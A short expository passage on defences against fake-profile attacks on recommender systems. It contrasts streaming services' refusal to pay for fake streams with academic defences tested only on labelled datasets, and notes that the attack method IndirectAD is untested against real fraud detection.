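The defences that services have publicly described, such as Apple Music's and Deezer's refusal to pay for fake streams, mostly concern fake activity itself and the money it earns. Adversarial training, denoising and PORE are academic proposals, and the evidence for them comes from stored datasets. Researchers usually add the fakes themselves, so they know which accounts are fake. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Attacks and detections in recommender systems*, conclude that existing defences rarely deal with the real, unlabelled data that an operator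 has. Tests of attacks have a similar gap. *IndirectAD*, for example, does not establish how its fake profiles would fare against the fraud and bot detection on a working service.
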